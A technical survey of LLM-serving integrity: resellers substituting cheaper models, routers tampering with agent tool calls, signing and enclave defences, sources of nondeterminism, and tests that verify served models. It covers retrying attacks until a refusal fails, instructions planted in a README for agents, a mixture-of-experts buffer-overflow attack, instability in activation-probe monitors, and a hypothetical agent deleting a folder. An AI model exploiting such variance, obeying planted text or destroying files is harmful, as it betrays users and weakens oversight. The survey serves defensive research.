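A router can also answer with a cheaper model than the one the customer pays for. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs" in *Real Money, Fake Models*. These services resell access to closed models through the seller's own accounts, get around the provider's regional restrictions, and do not disclose where requests go. OpenRouter is not one because it discloses its routes. Some sellers keep prices low by pooling free credits or reselling unused quotas, according to *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*.

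Zhang, Jiang and colleagues searched for shadow API addresses in the published code of papers from two 2024 conferences, then looked for other projects that used them. They found 17 services in 187 research papers. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the services, and four of the 17 have since closed. Between September and December 2025, the researchers audited three popular services in depth, testing eight models on each, or 24 endpoints in all.

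Accuracy fell most on MedQA, a set of questions from the US medical licensing exam. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% correctly through the official API but about 37% through each of the three resellers. The researchers also ran a fingerprint test, which compares an endpoint's answers with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 endpoints failed because their answers looked more like another model's, but Gemini 2.5 Flash passed at all three resellers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues suggest that the resellers may have served the real model with its reasoning reduced or turned off to save money.

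This case shows why the audit separates three claims. A fall in accuracy shows only that an endpoint behaves differently, which could be due to changed settings, hidden instructions or shortened prompts. A fingerprint that matches a specific other model is evidence of substitution. Proving substitution would require knowing what runs on the seller's machines, which no outside test can establish. In the audit, a "deceptive model claim" is a mismatch between the advertised model and the one the fingerprint suggests, whatever the seller intended.

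Chance is unlikely to explain 11 failures. In a trial with known models, the fingerprint test wrongly flagged correct models 3% of the time, so 24 endpoints serving the models they advertised would produce fewer than one failure on average. The individual matches are less certain. At two resellers, the endpoints sold as GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, but accuracy on a difficult mathematics contest fell by only 2 to 8 percentage points, much less than expected from such a swap. Four of the 11 failures matched a larger or newer model from the same family, which could mean that the seller's list of models was out of date or that the test failed to distinguish closely related models.

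Substitution also undermines safety testing. Under one jailbreak, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged a harmfulness score of 0.90 out of 1 through the official API, but about 0.67 through the resellers. An operator who tested the model through a reseller and then moved to the official API would have underestimated the risk.

Price is at best a rough guide. Wu and colleagues compared the relays' answers to factual and reasoning questions with official ones. They flagged seven of the ten relays that charged less than the official price and two of the ten that charged that price or more, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found no relationship between price and loss of accuracy, though their sample of 24 endpoints was too small to rule one out.

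### Replies signed by the provider

Statistical tests can look for a substituted model, but they cannot show that a particular command came from the model. A digital signature can. Luo and colleagues built a system called sign-c, which works as follows:

1. The operator installs a small program, called a shim, between the agent and the router. The shim already holds the provider's public key and the rule that replies on this route must have a signature. Both have to arrive by a channel the router does not control.
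2. The shim signs the request and sends it through the router.
3. After the model replies, the provider's gateway picks out the parts that determine what the agent will do, which are the tool calls, their arguments and the reason the model stopped. It puts them into a standard form.
4. The gateway signs a short record and attaches the signature to the reply.
5. The shim rebuilds the record from the reply it received. It passes the reply to the agent only if the record matches the signature.

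The record is

b = (s, t, H(q), H(c))

where s is the session, t is the turn within it, q is the request, c is the set of tool calls in standard form, and H is a hash function. If the router changes one letter of a command, H(c) changes and the signature no longer matches. The session and turn numbers prevent the router from reusing an old command with a valid signature. Removing the signature doesn't help the router either, because the shim rejects unsigned replies.

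Signing the whole reply would be simpler, but honest routers often reorder fields or change spacing, which would invalidate the signature. Such changes don't affect the standard form.

In tests, the system rejected every altered reply and none of 694 genuine ones. It added a median of 2.97 milliseconds to each call, or 0.0167% of the time the model took to answer. However, the only harmless changes tested were to spacing and field order, on one router. Luo and colleagues did not test routers that convert replies from one provider's format to another's, although this conversion is one of the main reasons people use routers.

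The signature does not cover ordinary text, so an agent that runs code taken from the body of a reply would need a version that does. The signature also does not hide data, so a router can still copy passwords from the prompt unless the operator turns on the system's optional encryption. That encryption leaves only routing details, such as the model name, readable.

The main obstacle to signing is that the provider has to take part. In April 2026, Liu and colleagues knew of no major provider that signed its tool calls. Luo and colleagues ran the signing gateway themselves. They propose that providers put the signature in a reply header, which existing agents could ignore until they can check it.

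### Routers inside attested hardware

The second remedy prevents the router's operator from reading or changing the traffic, and it requires nothing from the provider. It relies on an enclave, a part of a computer that the processor isolates so that even the machine's administrator cannot see or alter what runs inside.

Isolation is useful only if the customer knows which program is in the enclave. The hardware therefore computes a hash of the exact software it has loaded, called a measurement, and signs a statement containing it. This signed statement is the attestation. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, used it to build a router called AEGIS:

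1. The router's operator publishes the source code for the part that will handle plain text and records the release in a public log.
2. The customer reviews the code, builds the program from it and notes the resulting measurement.
3. At the start of a session, software on the customer's machine sends the enclave a fresh random number.
4. The enclave returns an attestation containing its measurement, the random number and a hash of the certificate that identifies its encrypted connection.
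5. The customer's software checks the hardware maker's signature and all three values. Only then does it send the prompt.
6. The enclave decrypts the prompt, forwards it unchanged to a provider address fixed in the measured software, and returns the reply unchanged.

The random number stops the operator from reusing an old attestation, and the certificate check stops it from presenting an enclave's genuine attestation while the customer's connection ends elsewhere. Accounts and billing stay outside the enclave, in software that never receives the text.

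AEGIS blocked every kind of attack that Liu and colleagues had described. It added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request, compared with 3.7 for the same router without an enclave. Opening each AEGIS session took another 12 milliseconds. For a 4-megabyte request, such as a prompt with several images, AEGIS added 183 milliseconds.

The two remedies protect against different things:

| What a dishonest router might try | Provider-signed replies | Attested router |
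|---|---|---|
| Change a tool call | The shim rejects the reply | The operator cannot alter the text |
| Change the explanation around it | Not detected | The operator cannot alter the text |
| Copy passwords from the prompt | Possible without the optional encryption | The operator cannot read the text |
| Send the request to an unapproved provider | The shim rejects the reply because the key is wrong | The enclave refuses the address |
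| Overstate the number of tokens used | Not covered | Not covered |
| Refuse to forward the request | The agent sees a failure | The agent sees a failure |

The operator of an attested router can still see the size and timing of each encrypted piece of a reply, and researchers have reconstructed text from such patterns. The customer also has to trust the hardware maker, and attackers have broken enclaves before.

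Reviewing the code matters just as much, because an attestation identifies a program but doesn't show that it is trustworthy. Xie, Wu and colleagues kept the part that handles plain text to 851 lines so that customers could realistically review it. They planted ten faults in a small test version and asked two coding agents to find them. Claude Code found all ten and Codex found eight. This is encouraging, but the researchers knew what kinds of fault they had planted, and a malicious author would try harder to hide one.

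AEGIS is a research prototype. Xie and colleagues name OpenGradient, RedPill and Phala as companies that already offer attested routers, but say customers can check the attestation only after they have sent the prompt. By then, a dishonest router operator could already have copied it. None of the ordinary services that Wu and colleagues tested offered signatures or attestation. For most agent operators, the practical choice is therefore to call the provider directly or to run their own router and keep it patched. Those who must use someone else's router can at least keep credentials out of the traffic and require approval before the agent runs a command.

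## Why the same prompt gives different outputs, and what that does to safety

An operator who resends a suspicious prompt may get a different command back even if nobody has tampered with anything. This has four main causes: the serving software picks tokens at random, rounding errors change with the server's load, some models route tokens internally in a way that magnifies those errors, and the model or its settings may have changed since the first request. Random sampling seems to have the largest effect on whether a model refuses a harmful request. Rounding affects refusals much less, but it makes incidents hard to replay.

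### Random sampling

The serving software usually divides every logit by a number called the temperature, T, before converting the logits to probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

If two tokens have logits of 3 and 1, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 cuts the less likely token's probability from about 12% to just under 2%. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most likely token, a method called greedy decoding. Developers use higher temperatures to get more varied text and to let a model try several lines of reasoning.

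Reusing a seed, the number that starts a random number generator, can make the draws repeatable. But the text repeats only if the logits are also the same each time, and on a shared server they usually are not.

### Why rounding depends on other people's requests

Computers store most numbers with limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. Starting with the large number gives

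1,000 + 4 = 1,004, which rounds to 1,000
1,000 + 4 = 1,004, which rounds to 1,000

Starting with the small numbers gives

4 + 4 = 8
1,000 + 8 = 1,008, which rounds to 1,010

Real hardware keeps more digits, but a language model performs a vast number of additions for every token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (He, 2025), from the AI research company Thinking Machines Lab, gives an example in which adding the same eight numbers in different orders produces 102 different totals.

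The same prompt can give different results because the order in which a server adds numbers depends on the batch size, the number of requests it processes together. On a busy server, each core can add up all the numbers for one request. On a quiet server this would leave cores idle, so the software splits one request's sum among several cores and combines the subtotals at the end. Both methods are correct, but they round differently. The customer cannot see or control how busy the server is, so the results appear to vary at random. Engineers often blame the graphics processor, whose many cores may finish in an unpredictable order. Horace He argues that this is mostly wrong for language models, since a processor that repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times gave identical results every time.

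To measure the effect, He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, at temperature zero. The answers, each 1,000 tokens long, came in 80 versions, and the most common appeared 78 times. All were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". He then replaced the relevant kernels, the small programs that run on the graphics processor, with batch-invariant ones, which add numbers in the same order at every batch size. After this change, all 1,000 answers were identical.

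Servers process long prompts in pieces and reuse earlier work, which can also change the order. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a test of SGLang, an open-source inference server, with prompts cut from the same long text. Over 50 trials, normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs for one prompt length, while deterministic mode produced a single output for every prompt.

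### Mixture-of-experts models

Many large models contain groups of sub-networks called experts. For each token, a component called the router (unrelated to the services that pass requests to providers) scores the experts and selects the few with the highest scores. If two experts have nearly equal scores, a rounding error can change which one the router selects. *Miles v0.1* (2026), a report on training software, gives an example in which a token goes to experts 2 and 7 in one run and to experts 2 and 8 in another. The choice can change separately at every layer and for every token. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes the same problem for tokens near a router's decision boundary. Both reports concern differences between training and inference software, but a change in batch size could presumably have the same effect.

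In a mixture-of-experts model, a tiny rounding error can change which expert is chosen, and because experts have different weights, the logits can then change much more. Routing may not need a separate remedy, however, because Qwen3-235B is a mixture-of-experts model and fixing the order of the additions was enough to make its answers identical.

*Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* (2024) shows that when a server limits how many tokens each expert accepts, other requests in the batch can fill an expert's quota and push a token to a different expert. An attacker could use this to change the answer to someone else's request. The attack failed when the researchers put the victim's request first in the batch, because the server they modelled assigned experts in batch order. Batch-invariant kernels would not stop this attack because it depends on the quota, not on rounding.

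### Changes of model or settings

The same prompt can give different outputs because a provider has replaced the model behind an unpinned name or changed the sampling software around a pinned one. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that the number and version of the graphics processors can also change greedy outputs significantly. The effect was strongest in reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering, so a small early difference can lead to a different conclusion.

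Providers can help customers recognise such changes. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's 2024 documentation described a seed setting and a "system fingerprint" that helped customers track changes on OpenAI's side. Even with both, OpenAI promised only "mostly consistent" outputs.

### How often a token changes

Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *MarginGate*, measured how often batching changes a token at temperature zero. They ran five open-weight models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on mathematics and coding problems. They compared each batched run with a batch-invariant reference and counted tokens only up to the first difference, because the model generates later tokens from different text. Between 0.3% and 1.3% of tokens changed, depending on the model and the problems.

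Nearly all the changes were swaps between leading candidates. In four of the five models, the reference token was always among the batched run's top three. This is as expected, because rounding moves the logits only slightly. If rounding shifts each logit by at most ε, the top token stays on top whenever it leads the runner-up by more than 2ε, since the worst case lowers its logit by ε and raises the runner-up's by ε.

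Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, found an even sharper pattern in a small Qwen model. Batching changed 62 of 32,640 tokens, and in every case the top token had led the runner-up by less than 0.05. Only 4.3% of all tokens had such a small lead.

Even a low rate affects many complete outputs. If each token has a 0.3% chance of changing, independently of the others, the chance that a 300-token output changes somewhere is

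1 − 0.997^300 ≈ 59%

The formula is only approximate because some prompts have many near-ties and others have none, so fewer outputs diverge than the average rate suggests. The rate also depends on which batch sizes occur, because some use the same order of additions. The formula was still accurate in another of Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's tests, where batching changed 197 of about 30,000 tokens in answers that averaged 119 tokens. The formula gives 54% for the share of answers that diverge, and the measured share was 53.8%.

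A test can also miss the effect. With a related Qwen model, batching changed the gap between the top two logits at over half the positions when the text was 256 tokens long. It changed none at 512 tokens, because at that length the software happened to add numbers in the same order with or without batching. An operator who tested only 512-token prompts would wrongly conclude that the server was deterministic.

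### How often refusals change

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) gave 876 harmful requests to four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures. A separate model labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance. Depending on the model tested, 18% to 28% of requests had answers with different labels across the 20 runs. The table shows the share of requests whose labels differed within the five runs at a single temperature.

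| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

Many of these changes were between a refusal and a partial answer. Over all 20 runs, an average of 24.9% of requests changed label. This falls to 17.8% if partial answers count as compliance, and to 11.4% if they count as refusals. The instability was concentrated in borderline requests. In the results for Llama, the label was unstable for 89% of the 112 requests about copyrighted material but for none of the 15 about self-harm.

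Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, tested the effect of batching alone, with the temperature at zero. According to automatic scoring of three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, batching changed 0.51% of results on safety prompts and 0.14% on ordinary tasks. Kadadekar then checked 63 apparent changes by hand and judged only 17 to be real. Most of the others were scoring errors, such as counting a reworded refusal as a change. This lowered the estimate to about 0.16%, though that figure depends on one person's judgement.

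In a wider test of 15 models, which used only automatic scoring, rates ranged from zero to 2.39%. The models changed from compliance to refusal about twice as often as the reverse (159 against 81), so batching did not make them less safe on balance.

Kadadekar also reran 55 cases in which the score had changed before. The score changed again in 22 cases with ordinary kernels and in none with batch-invariant kernels. The 55 cases were chosen for being unstable, so 22 in 55 is not a typical rate. But the difference between the kernels is good evidence that the order of additions caused these changes.

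The 18% to 28% and 0.16% figures differ so much mainly because they measure different things. Larsen counted requests whose label changed at least once in 20 runs, most of them with random sampling. Kadadekar compared pairs of runs without sampling. Larsen's results at temperature zero are more comparable, but they are still 5% to 12%. The number of runs does not explain this gap, because four further runs with a 0.16% chance of change would affect only about 0.6% of requests. Errors by the judge explain part of it. At temperature zero, Qwen 2.5 gave five identical answers to 154 requests, and the judge still gave conflicting labels for nine of them. The different models and the many borderline requests probably explain much of the rest.

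Sampling therefore appears to cause many more inconsistent refusals than batching does, at least in small models. Neither study tested frontier models or agents with tools.

### Weak tests and repeated attacks

Running a prompt once gives weak evidence that a model will refuse it. For Llama, a single run chosen from Larsen's 20 matched the majority label for 92.5% of requests, so testing each request once would mislabel about one in 13. With ten runs, agreement rose to 97.8%. At temperature zero, a single run matched the majority of five runs 98.7% of the time.

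The majority label is also too lenient for an agent with shell access. A model that refuses 19 times out of 20 to upload a password file counts as refusing, but it would still upload the file once in every 20 attempts. The operator needs to know how often the harmful action occurs, and measuring that usually takes far more than ten runs.

An attacker can try again after a refusal, and the chance of at least one success grows with each attempt. Larsen found 454 combinations of model and request, about 13% of the total, in which the model complied at least once. For half of these, an attacker would need no more than two tries on average. Judging by Larsen's other figures, the model complied every time in roughly 55 of the 454.

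Attacks on agents can repeat without further effort from the attacker. If someone plants an instruction in a popular project's README file, every agent that opens the file gives the attack another chance to succeed.

### Replaying an incident

Suppose the agent fixing auth.ts deletes a folder, but when an investigator resends the same prompt, the model returns a harmless command. The investigator cannot tell from one replay whether the deletion came from an unlucky draw, a changed model or a router that tampered with the traffic. Repeating the prompt several hundred times gives better evidence. If the destructive command appears in 2% of runs, an unlucky draw is a good explanation. If it never appears, tampering or a changed model becomes more likely, though the command could still be a rare output.

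The agent's log therefore has to contain the model's outputs, because the operator may not be able to regenerate them. It should also record the full prompt, every tool result, the model ID, the temperature, the seed and any fingerprint the provider returns. An operator who hosts the model can add the software versions and the type of GPU. SGLang can return which experts a mixture-of-experts model used for each token. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) uses such records to make a model choose the same experts again during training, and an investigator could in principle use them the same way when rerunning a prompt.

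Replaying a whole job is harder than replaying one call. An agent that makes 20 calls with 300 output tokens each produces 6,000 tokens. If each token has a 0.3% chance of differing between runs, the chance that two runs match throughout is 0.997^6,000, or roughly one in 70 million. Most differences would only change the wording, but one changed word can lead the agent to open a different file, whose contents then affect every later call. Server load could therefore affect whether an agent reads a hostile README.

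### Effects on activation probes

Some safety monitors use probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) tested whether rounding also affects them. Khatri trained 768 probes on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, then changed the batch size and numerical precision.

Probes that read the prompt changed only 0.076% of their verdicts between the two runs. For probes that read the model's output, 2.8% of verdicts changed by the 20th generated token, almost all because the model had written different text. The rate was 12.9% where the texts had diverged and 0.15% where they matched.

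Average accuracy hid most of this. It moved by only 0.31 percentage points at the 20th token, because about as many verdicts changed in one direction as in the other. For a monitor that can stop an agent, it matters which verdicts change, because one missed alarm may let a harmful command run. Khatri recommends checking agreement on individual examples. The probes classified film reviews and spam, but Khatri expects safety probes to be more sensitive because their cases are harder to separate.

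An operator can avoid much of the problem by using probes that read the prompt. For probes that read the output, Khatri suggests either batch-invariant generation or running the finished text through the model again under fixed settings before applying the probe.

### Remedies and their costs

Setting the temperature to zero removes random sampling at no computing cost. Removing the effects of rounding is more expensive.

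| Remedy | How it works | Measured cost | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant kernels | Add numbers in the same order at every batch size | 24–36% less output per second | Slow down every request in the batch |
| Full verification | Recomputes all tokens in fixed-size groups and corrects any that differ | 48–72% more time per request | Needs special server software |
| Selective verification | Recomputes only tokens with a close runner-up | 9–85% more time per request | Depends on a threshold found by testing |
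| Margin training | Fine-tunes the model to widen the gap between its top two tokens | 1.3–2.9 percentage points of accuracy | Reduces changes without eliminating them |
| 32-bit arithmetic | Makes rounding errors far smaller | About twice the memory and computation | Makes changes very rare, not impossible |

These costs come from different models and machines, so they give only a rough comparison.

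Batch-invariant kernels are the most direct remedy, but they slow inference. In He's first version, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55, and a better kernel reduced this to 42. LMSYS later reported an average slowdown of 34% in SGLang and recommended using them mainly for debugging and reproducibility. At that time, SGLang's version did not support mixture-of-experts models.

The kernels are wasteful when few requests need exact repeatability. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, sent a server 11 requests at once, only one of which needed it. SGLang's deterministic mode slowed all 11 and cut output from 931 to 415 tokens per second. Their system generates tokens normally, then recomputes them in groups of a fixed size so that the order of additions is always the same. If a token differs, the server goes back to that point and continues from the corrected text. It does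 this extra work only for requests marked as needing repeatability, and the same 11 requests ran at 911 tokens per second. An operator could therefore turn it on for safety tests and leave it off for ordinary traffic.

Chu and colleagues' system reduces the work further by recomputing a token only if its lead over the second most likely token is below a threshold. For Llama-3.1-8B, it checked 18.6% of tokens and made every test output match the reference. This added 29% to the running time, compared with 65% for checking every token. But for a reasoning model with many near-ties, it checked half of the tokens and added 85%, compared with 72% for checking every token.

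The threshold also comes from experiments rather than a proof. Chu and colleagues measured rounding errors in Llama that suggested a threshold of about 1.8, but some outputs still differed at 2.0, so they had to raise it to 4.0. New prompts might require a higher one.

Margin training changes the model instead of the server. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty added a penalty to the usual training loss,

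max(0, m − g)

where g is the gap between the top two logits and m is the gap they wanted. The penalty is zero once the gap is large enough. The training reduced changed tokens by 35% and the share of answers that diverged from 53.8% to 38.1%. It also reduced accuracy on mathematics problems from 35.9% to 33.1%. The benefit did not carry over to coding problems, and the remaining changes occurred at gaps as large as before. The trained models had fewer than 500 million parameters, so the results may not apply to the models behind most agents. Margin training could help where slightly fewer changes are worth a small loss of accuracy, but it cannot make an incident reliably replayable.

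Khatri saw no token change between batch sizes with 32-bit arithmetic, and neither did Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty. Using 32-bit arithmetic may suit an operator who wants to replay one incident on a small model and does not mind waiting.

A self-hosting operator can choose any of these remedies, but a customer of a managed API can use only those the provider offers. None of them helps if the provider changes the model.

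### Can determinism hide failures?

Joshi and colleagues argue against making deterministic inference the default, because a test that always gives the same output can hide rare failures. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to some prompt 1% of the time under random sampling, and its most likely answer is a refusal. With greedy decoding, a tester will see only the refusal, however often they repeat the test. Sixteen random samples have about a 15% chance of including at least one harmful answer. Determinism also helps an attacker who finds a prompt that works, since it will work every time.

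They propose two goals that are less strict than identical text. The first is a stable distribution of outputs, so that a harmful answer that appears 1% of the time today still appears 1% of the time tomorrow. The second is stable meaning, even if the wording varies. Both are reasonable for an agent, whose operator seldom cares about exact wording but cares a great deal whether destructive commands have become more frequent.

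Their objection is strongest when an operator tests at temperature zero and then runs the agent at a higher temperature. It is weaker against batch-invariant kernels, which do not require greedy decoding. SGLang's deterministic mode also works with random sampling because it computes the random noise from a seed. The same prompt and seed always give the same output, while a new seed can give a different one. An operator can run a prompt with 1,000 seeds and exactly replay any run that produces a destructive command.

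A defence can also use the variation while the agent is working. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) samples many candidate outputs at each step to estimate the risk of a rare but harmful one. In tests with GPT-4o, raising the number of candidates from one to 1,000 steadily reduced the attack success rate. The paper recommends 200 as a compromise between safety and cost, but sampling 200 candidates at each step would still be expensive for an agent that makes hundreds of calls in one job.

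## Testing whether an endpoint serves the claimed model

Outputs vary even when a provider serves the model it claims to, so an operator checking an endpoint has to decide between two hypotheses. The null hypothesis is that the provider ran the advertised model at the advertised precision with the agreed sampling settings, and that any difference from a trusted copy's outputs is numerical noise. The alternative is that the provider changed the weights, the precision or the sampler.

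A test turns the endpoint's output into a score and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold increases the test's power, which is the share of real changes it catches, but also flags more honest providers. An operator who tests one honest endpoint every day at a 5% false-alarm rate will get about 18 false alarms a year.

### Faults at honest providers

Providers can serve a faulty model without meaning to. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults that degraded Claude's answers in August and September 2025. The first sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer prompts. It affected 0.8% of that model's requests at first and, after a routine load-balancing change, 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server, and their later messages tended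 to go there too.

The second fault occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that did not belong, such as Thai characters in an English answer or obvious syntax errors in code. The third came from a compiler bug that could exclude the most probable token. It depended on batch size and whether debugging tools were running, so a prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. This fault seems particularly bad for an agent because the most probable token in a shell command is often the only correct one.

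None of these faults involved new weights or a new model name. Anthropic's evaluations missed them, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic's privacy controls also kept engineers from reading many of the affected conversations. The company said it never reduces quality because of demand or server load, and promised to run quality tests continuously on its production systems.

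Companies that host open weights have similar problems. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* says that the company's Kimi K2 model performs inconsistently across hosts, and offers a public benchmark for comparing them. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the benchmark sends each host a fixed set of prompts and compares the resulting tool calls with those from Moonshot's own service. Some hosts reached only 61% to 72% similarity.

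An honest host can still get a low score. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* recommends copies of Kimi K2 with updated chat templates, so a host using an old template might fail even with the right weights. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes a later version of the benchmark, which adds long mathematics problems to expose quantisation damage that short tests miss. Moonshot also gives hosts early access to new models so they can find such faults before customers do.

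### Token-DiFR: replaying the random choices

A tool-call benchmark can reveal large differences but is too coarse for small ones. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues proposed a much finer test, Token-DiFR, in *DiFR* (November 2025). It removes sampling randomness so that only differences in the logits remain.

Most modern inference servers, including vLLM, sample by a method called Gumbel-Max. For each possible token i, the server draws a random number g(i) from a particular distribution, the Gumbel distribution. It then outputs the token with the highest total

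z(i) + T × g(i)

where z(i) is the logit and T the temperature. This chooses each token with the same probability as ordinary sampling. But the seed determines all the random numbers, so anyone who knows the seed can draw the same ones. The test works as follows:

1. The operator sends a prompt with a chosen seed and keeps the reply.
2. The operator runs the prompt and the reply together through a trusted copy of the model. One pass gives the logits at every position, which is faster than generating the text again.
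3. At each position, the operator adds the same noise and finds v, the token that the trusted copy would have chosen.
4. The operator compares v with c, the token that the provider returned: score = [z(v) + T × g(v)] − [z(c) + T × g(c)]
5. The operator caps very high scores, averages the rest with them over many tokens, and raises an alarm if the average exceeds the threshold.

The score is zero when the tokens match and reaches its maximum when the sampling settings should have excluded the provider's token. The threshold comes from honest runs on trusted machines, which can include several types of GPU if the operator accepts all of them.

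Suppose the agent fixing auth.ts is about to delete a folder of compiled files, the temperature is 1, and the trusted copy gives these invented logits for the folder's name:

| Next token | Logit | Noise from the seed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| build | 3.0 | 0.2 | 3.2 |
| dist | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| src | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.2 |

The trusted copy chooses "dist", even though "build" has the higher logit. The score is 0 if the provider also returned "dist", 3.5 − 3.2 = 0.3 if it returned "build", and 3.5 − 0.2 = 3.3 if it returned "src".

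Karvonen and colleagues measured these scores for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In one set-up that served the model as claimed, about one token in 100 scored above 0.10 and one in 10,000 above 2.47, leaving aside tokens that the sampling settings excluded. After quantisation to 4 bits, one in 100 scored above 1.35. A score of 3.3 is therefore suspicious, but it does not prove that the model was changed, because an agent that outputs 90,000 tokens during a long job would produce about nine scores above 2.47 even with the claimed model.

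### What Token-DiFR can detect

More than 98% of tokens typically matched when the provider was honest, though the rate fell to 95% in one honest set-up with different inference software. The 4-bit models matched on 92% to 93% of tokens, so the test has to combine many tokens.

With 300 tokens from Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 4-bit batch scored higher than an honest one 99.93% of the time. This measure, called AUC, is 50% for a test no better than chance. A stricter version, which counts only thresholds with at most 1% false alarms, gave 97.7% with 300 tokens and 100% with 1,000.

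Smaller changes took more text to detect. Reliably detecting that the model's cache of intermediate results was stored at 8 bits took between 3,000 and 10,000 tokens. When the honest baseline combined several types of processor, the standard score could not detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, even with 10,000 tokens. A few thousand tokens were enough when the baseline and the tested endpoint used the same hardware and software.

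Karvonen and colleagues also simulated a faulty sampler that ignored the logits for 1% of tokens and picked at random from the most likely candidates. They detected this in Llama-3.1-8B with the standard score. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, they could detect the subtler version of the fault only after changing the average to give more weight to rare, large gaps. The same approach might expose a router that changes one package name in a long reply, although they did not test this.

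The operator also has to decide which differences are acceptable. One honest set-up of Qwen3-30B-A3B, run with Hugging Face software, differed from the reference about as much as a model with an 8-bit cache. Karvonen and colleagues left this set-up out of their main honest baseline. An operator who included it would get fewer false alarms but miss more real changes.

In November 2025, the researchers tried the method on five companies serving Llama 3.1 8B. They sent each company the same 2,000 prompts at temperature zero, because the test needs no seed at that setting. Groq's results were close to those of the full-precision model, and Silicon Flow's matched the 8-bit precision it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more, but Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older chat template, which probably explains much of their difference.

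Above temperature zero, the test works only if the host accepts a seed and discloses how it samples. The operator also needs the weights to calculate the logits in step 2, so a customer of a closed model cannot run the test. The developer can run it on its own servers, and doing so might have caught a fault like Anthropic's missing token much sooner, but customers would have to trust the developer's report of the result.

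### Tests that use only the returned text

Many hosts return text without a usable seed. The starting point for testing them is model equality testing, by Gao, Liang and Guestrin. The operator collects replies to the same prompts from the endpoint and from a trusted reference, then measures how similar they are, for example by counting the positions at which two replies have the same character. If k is this similarity, a and a′ are replies from the reference, and b and b′ are replies from the endpoint, the test calculates

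D = average k(a, a′) + average k(b, b′) − 2 × average k(a, b)

D is close to zero if replies from different sources resemble each other as much as replies from the same source. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) reports that the test flagged 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models.

The weakness of this approach is that honest hosts also change the text. They may add a default system prompt, choose another temperature or penalise repeated words. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, October 2026) presents a test designed to tolerate such choices while still catching a host that replaces only some of its replies.

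Their method runs each reply through a trusted copy of the claimed model and measures how surprising it is. A token's surprisal is s = −log p, where p is the probability that the trusted copy gave it. If H is the surprisal the model would expect at that position and σ² is its variance, the score for the whole reply is

r = Σ(s − H) / √Σσ²

Scores for replies the model wrote itself should average about zero, and only about one in 740 should be above 3. The method adjusts the temperature in this calculation until the batch's scores centre on zero, which compensates for changes that affect every reply. It then counts the replies that still score above 3. To set the threshold, Mei and colleagues ran the same procedure on 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and used the most demanding one. An endpoint failed if more than a set number of its 200 replies scored above 3. That number ranged from five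 to eight, depending on the model and type of request.

The test was run on 26 ordinary honest endpoints for two open-weight models, using 200 requests each time. No endpoint had a false-alarm rate above 6.9%. The test's power was measured by replacing 10% of the replies with replies from a different model. The table shows the detection rates for some of these substitutions.

| Claimed model | Substitute | Short replies | Long replies |
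|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from another host | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 89% | 100% |

The test's power was at least 69% in 13 of the 16 combinations of substitute, claimed model and reply length. It almost never detected the previous Qwen release when its developer served it and the replies were long. This matters because an older release of the same model is a natural choice for a host that wants to hide a substitution. Adapted versions of model equality testing and a related rank-based test, calibrated on the same legitimate configurations, never detected 10% substitution in the short-reply tests.

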